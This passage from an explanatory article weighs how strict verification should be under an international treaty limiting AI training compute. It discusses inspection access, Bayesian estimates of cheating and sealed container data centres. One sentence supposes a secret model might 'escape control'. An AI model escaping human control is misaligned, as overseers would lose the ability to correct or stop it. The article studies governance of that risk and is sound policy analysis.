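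The strictest draft increases the danger in one respect, because it treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. This rule removes the need to prove what a violator intended, but a hostile government could use evidence of a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP as a pretext for an attack. As Iraq in 2003 shows, inspectors may be unable to prevent a war even when they find no violation.

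### Should designers assume the worst?

Researchers disagree about how capable and determined a violator a treaty should be built to catch. If it must catch one with billions of dollars and excellent spies, verification requires access to almost everywhere, including military sites and secret research programmes, and governments may refuse to grant it. Planning for a less capable violator requires less access, but may leave each side too worried about the other to sign.

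Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Inspectors who count the weapons at a base also learn where they are and how well the base is protected. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, no agreement is acceptable to both, even though both would save money by arming less. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

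The case for assuming the worst rests on what a single missed violation could lead to. A secret model might bring a lasting advantage or escape control, and nobody could verifiably delete it afterwards, whereas a secret violation of a missile treaty adds some missiles to a large arsenal. Weak verification also does little to calm suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. If it searches with methods that have a 90% chance of exposing a violation and finds nothing, its estimate should fall to about 2%. If the methods have a 30% chance, its estimate should fall only to about 15%, and a government that feared losing everything might start a secret programme of its own.

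Designing for a difficult opponent also has practical advantages. Harack and colleagues choose pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals will still work if the technology or politics gets worse, and they think such proposals would probably also work in easier conditions. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI, but thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

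One argument for a milder design is that the likely alternative is no treaty. If negotiators insist on being able to catch a small secret run, the talks may fail and leave states free to train openly without limit. A dispute over inspections helped keep underground nuclear tests legal in much the same way. A limited treaty would still force a violator to work secretly, slowly and with fewer people. It could also start with large declared data centres and add checks as governments gained experience. Analysts of past agreements argue in War on the Rocks that arms control is possible even in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

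A state may also refuse access for reasons other than cheating. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to overthrow him. A government that keeps inspectors out of a military data centre might be hiding a forbidden run or only protecting its war plans. A treaty that treated every refusal as proof of cheating would also punish governments that had not cheated.

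Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument, so their draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. They acknowledge that other members might see this as unfair. The danger of this reduced access depends on how many chips the sites hold. With 1,000 H100s in total, they would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but with 100,000 they would need only 29 days.

Better technology might ease the trade-off. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect and seal a small data centre built into a shipping container, which its owner could then move to a secret location. Monitoring equipment inside would keep reporting that the chips were obeying the rules without revealing where they were. The idea is speculative. A rival might find the container by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the effect on the sensors, and the owner would have to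 bring the container back for repairs.

In one version, states would use the containers only to run existing models and would do all their training in large data centres at known locations. If one side broke the agreement, the other could attack its training facilities, but neither could easily destroy the AI that the other's armed forces relied on, which would reduce the temptation to strike first. A state could also hide its military uses of AI while still giving its rivals a good view of what it was training, which is the information they need most.

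Political timing may matter as much as technology. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman later found that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries. If that also holds for AI, a design that both governments reject today could become acceptable after a change of leadership. Some of the equipment takes years to develop, so researchers would have to start before either government agreed to use it.
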